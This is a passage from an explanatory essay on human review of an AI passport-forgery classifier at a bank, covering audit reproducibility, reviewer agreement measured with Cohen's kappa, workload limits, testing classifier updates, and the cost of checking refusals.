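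The auditor could run version 4.2 on the photograph again, confirm the score of 0.93, and compare it with the threshold. Different hardware may change the score's last decimal places, so the bank should state in advance how large a difference it will accept. The auditor could also recalculate the 12% from the bank's calibration data, repeat the enquiry to the issuing authority, and give the photograph to a new reviewer who doesn't know the outcome.

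Nobody can reproduce reviewer R17's first impression of the case. The auditor can check from the time stamps that R17 recorded it before the score appeared, but can't tell whether R17 paid attention for the full eight minutes the file was open.

Testing laboratories already keep records of this kind. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires enough detail for someone to repeat the work under conditions close to the original. A bank that rents its classifier may be unable to repeat a decision once the supplier retires the version it used. Its contract should require the supplier to keep each version for as long as applicants can challenge decisions based on it. The bank also needs a date for deleting the passport photographs it keeps for these challenges, because thieves could steal them.

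### Agreement, workload and updates

The bank can measure consistency by giving two reviewers the same documents separately. Suppose they examine 100 flagged documents:

| | Second reviewer refuses | Second reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer refuses | 30 | 12 |
| First reviewer accepts | 8 | 50 |

They agree on 80%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. The first refuses 42% and the second 38%, so if their decisions were unrelated they would agree on $0.42 \times 0.38 + 0.58 \times 0.62$, or about 52%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

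$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters most when refusals are rare. If each reviewer refused three of 100 unflagged documents, with no overlap, they would agree on 94%, yet kappa would be about −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

A higher kappa isn't always better. Two reviewers with the bank's usual error rates and unrelated mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.44 on flagged documents. A kappa of 0.58 could therefore mean that they make the same mistakes, although 100 documents are too few to be sure. If both learned the same bad rule about lifted laminate, kappa could be 1.

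Reviewers also need enough time to follow the procedure. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of specialists to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A bank should set a maximum number of cases per reviewer per day. When more cases arrive than reviewers can handle within that limit, the bank should make applicants wait longer or bring in more staff, because faster reviews would change the error rates its thresholds depend on.

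Every update to the classifier requires a new test, even if the supplier calls the update minor. The bank should run the old and new versions on the same documents. Suppose the old version catches 95 of 100 test forgeries, and the new one catches 90 of those 95 and no others. If the versions were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the old one would be only 1 in 32. The figure in the message "about 12 in 100" also applies only to the old version, so the bank has to recalculate it before reviewers see scores from the new one.

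The bank should decide in advance when to suspend refusals. For example, it could plant 50 genuine but wrongly flagged documents a month and do so if reviewers reject 17 or more. At the reviewers' usual error rate of 20%, this would cause a false alarm about one month in 70. If the rate doubled to 40%, the bank would have an 84% chance of noticing within a month. During a suspension, it could check flagged applicants' passports at a branch.

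Reviewers can't do this monitoring alone, because they see one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time, systemic and compliance. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns over weeks and can have the model retrained. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. They tried their template on four uses of AI and found that it exposed risks people might have overlooked, but they didn't measure whether it reduced errors.

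ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit themselves. Certification can show that a bank has a system for doing these things, but the standard does not limit how many honest people the bank may refuse.

### Whether the procedure costs too much

The obvious objection is that all this checking defeats the purpose of automation. For the invented bank, suppose the issuing authority answers 100 of its 125 enquiries. The other 25 cases go to a second reviewer, along with 30 where the first reviewer changed their mind after seeing the score. The extra costs per 10,000 applications might be:

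| Extra work | Cost |
|---|---|
| 293 accepted documents mixed into the queue, at 10 each | 2,930 |
| Recording two judgements in 586 reviews, at 2 each | 1,172 |
| 125 enquiries to issuing authorities, at 15 each | 1,875 |
| 55 blind second reviews, at 10 each | 550 |
| 10 appeals, at 30 each | 300 |
| Total | 6,827 |

Checking the proposed refusals would cost about 7% of the 97,000 the bank saves by not reviewing every application, though testing and audits would add to that. If the authorities' answers are reliable and the second reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewers', the checks would reduce wrong refusals from 40 to about two and let in about two more forgers. If a wrong refusal costs 1,000, the benefit is roughly 35,000. If the bank counts only the 50 it loses itself on each wrong refusal, the savings don't cover the losses from the extra forgers. The procedure costs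 society little, but a bank that ignores applicants' losses would lose money on it and probably won't adopt it unless the law or the threat of compensation claims forces it to.

A more serious objection is that human review may make decisions worse. *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment on automated advice, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendation, and more confident in the result. According to its full title, keeping a person involved also made decisions less accurate. An organisation could therefore pay for review that gives it false confidence. If tests show that reviewers add more errors than they remove, the money is better spent on outside evidence and appeals.

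The procedure also has to fit the time available for the decision. An analyst with 79 seconds per order can't record two judgements and wait for a second reviewer, but the retailer can text the cardholder to ask whether they placed the order. A police force has far less excuse for skipping steps before an arrest, because it usually has days to check a match.
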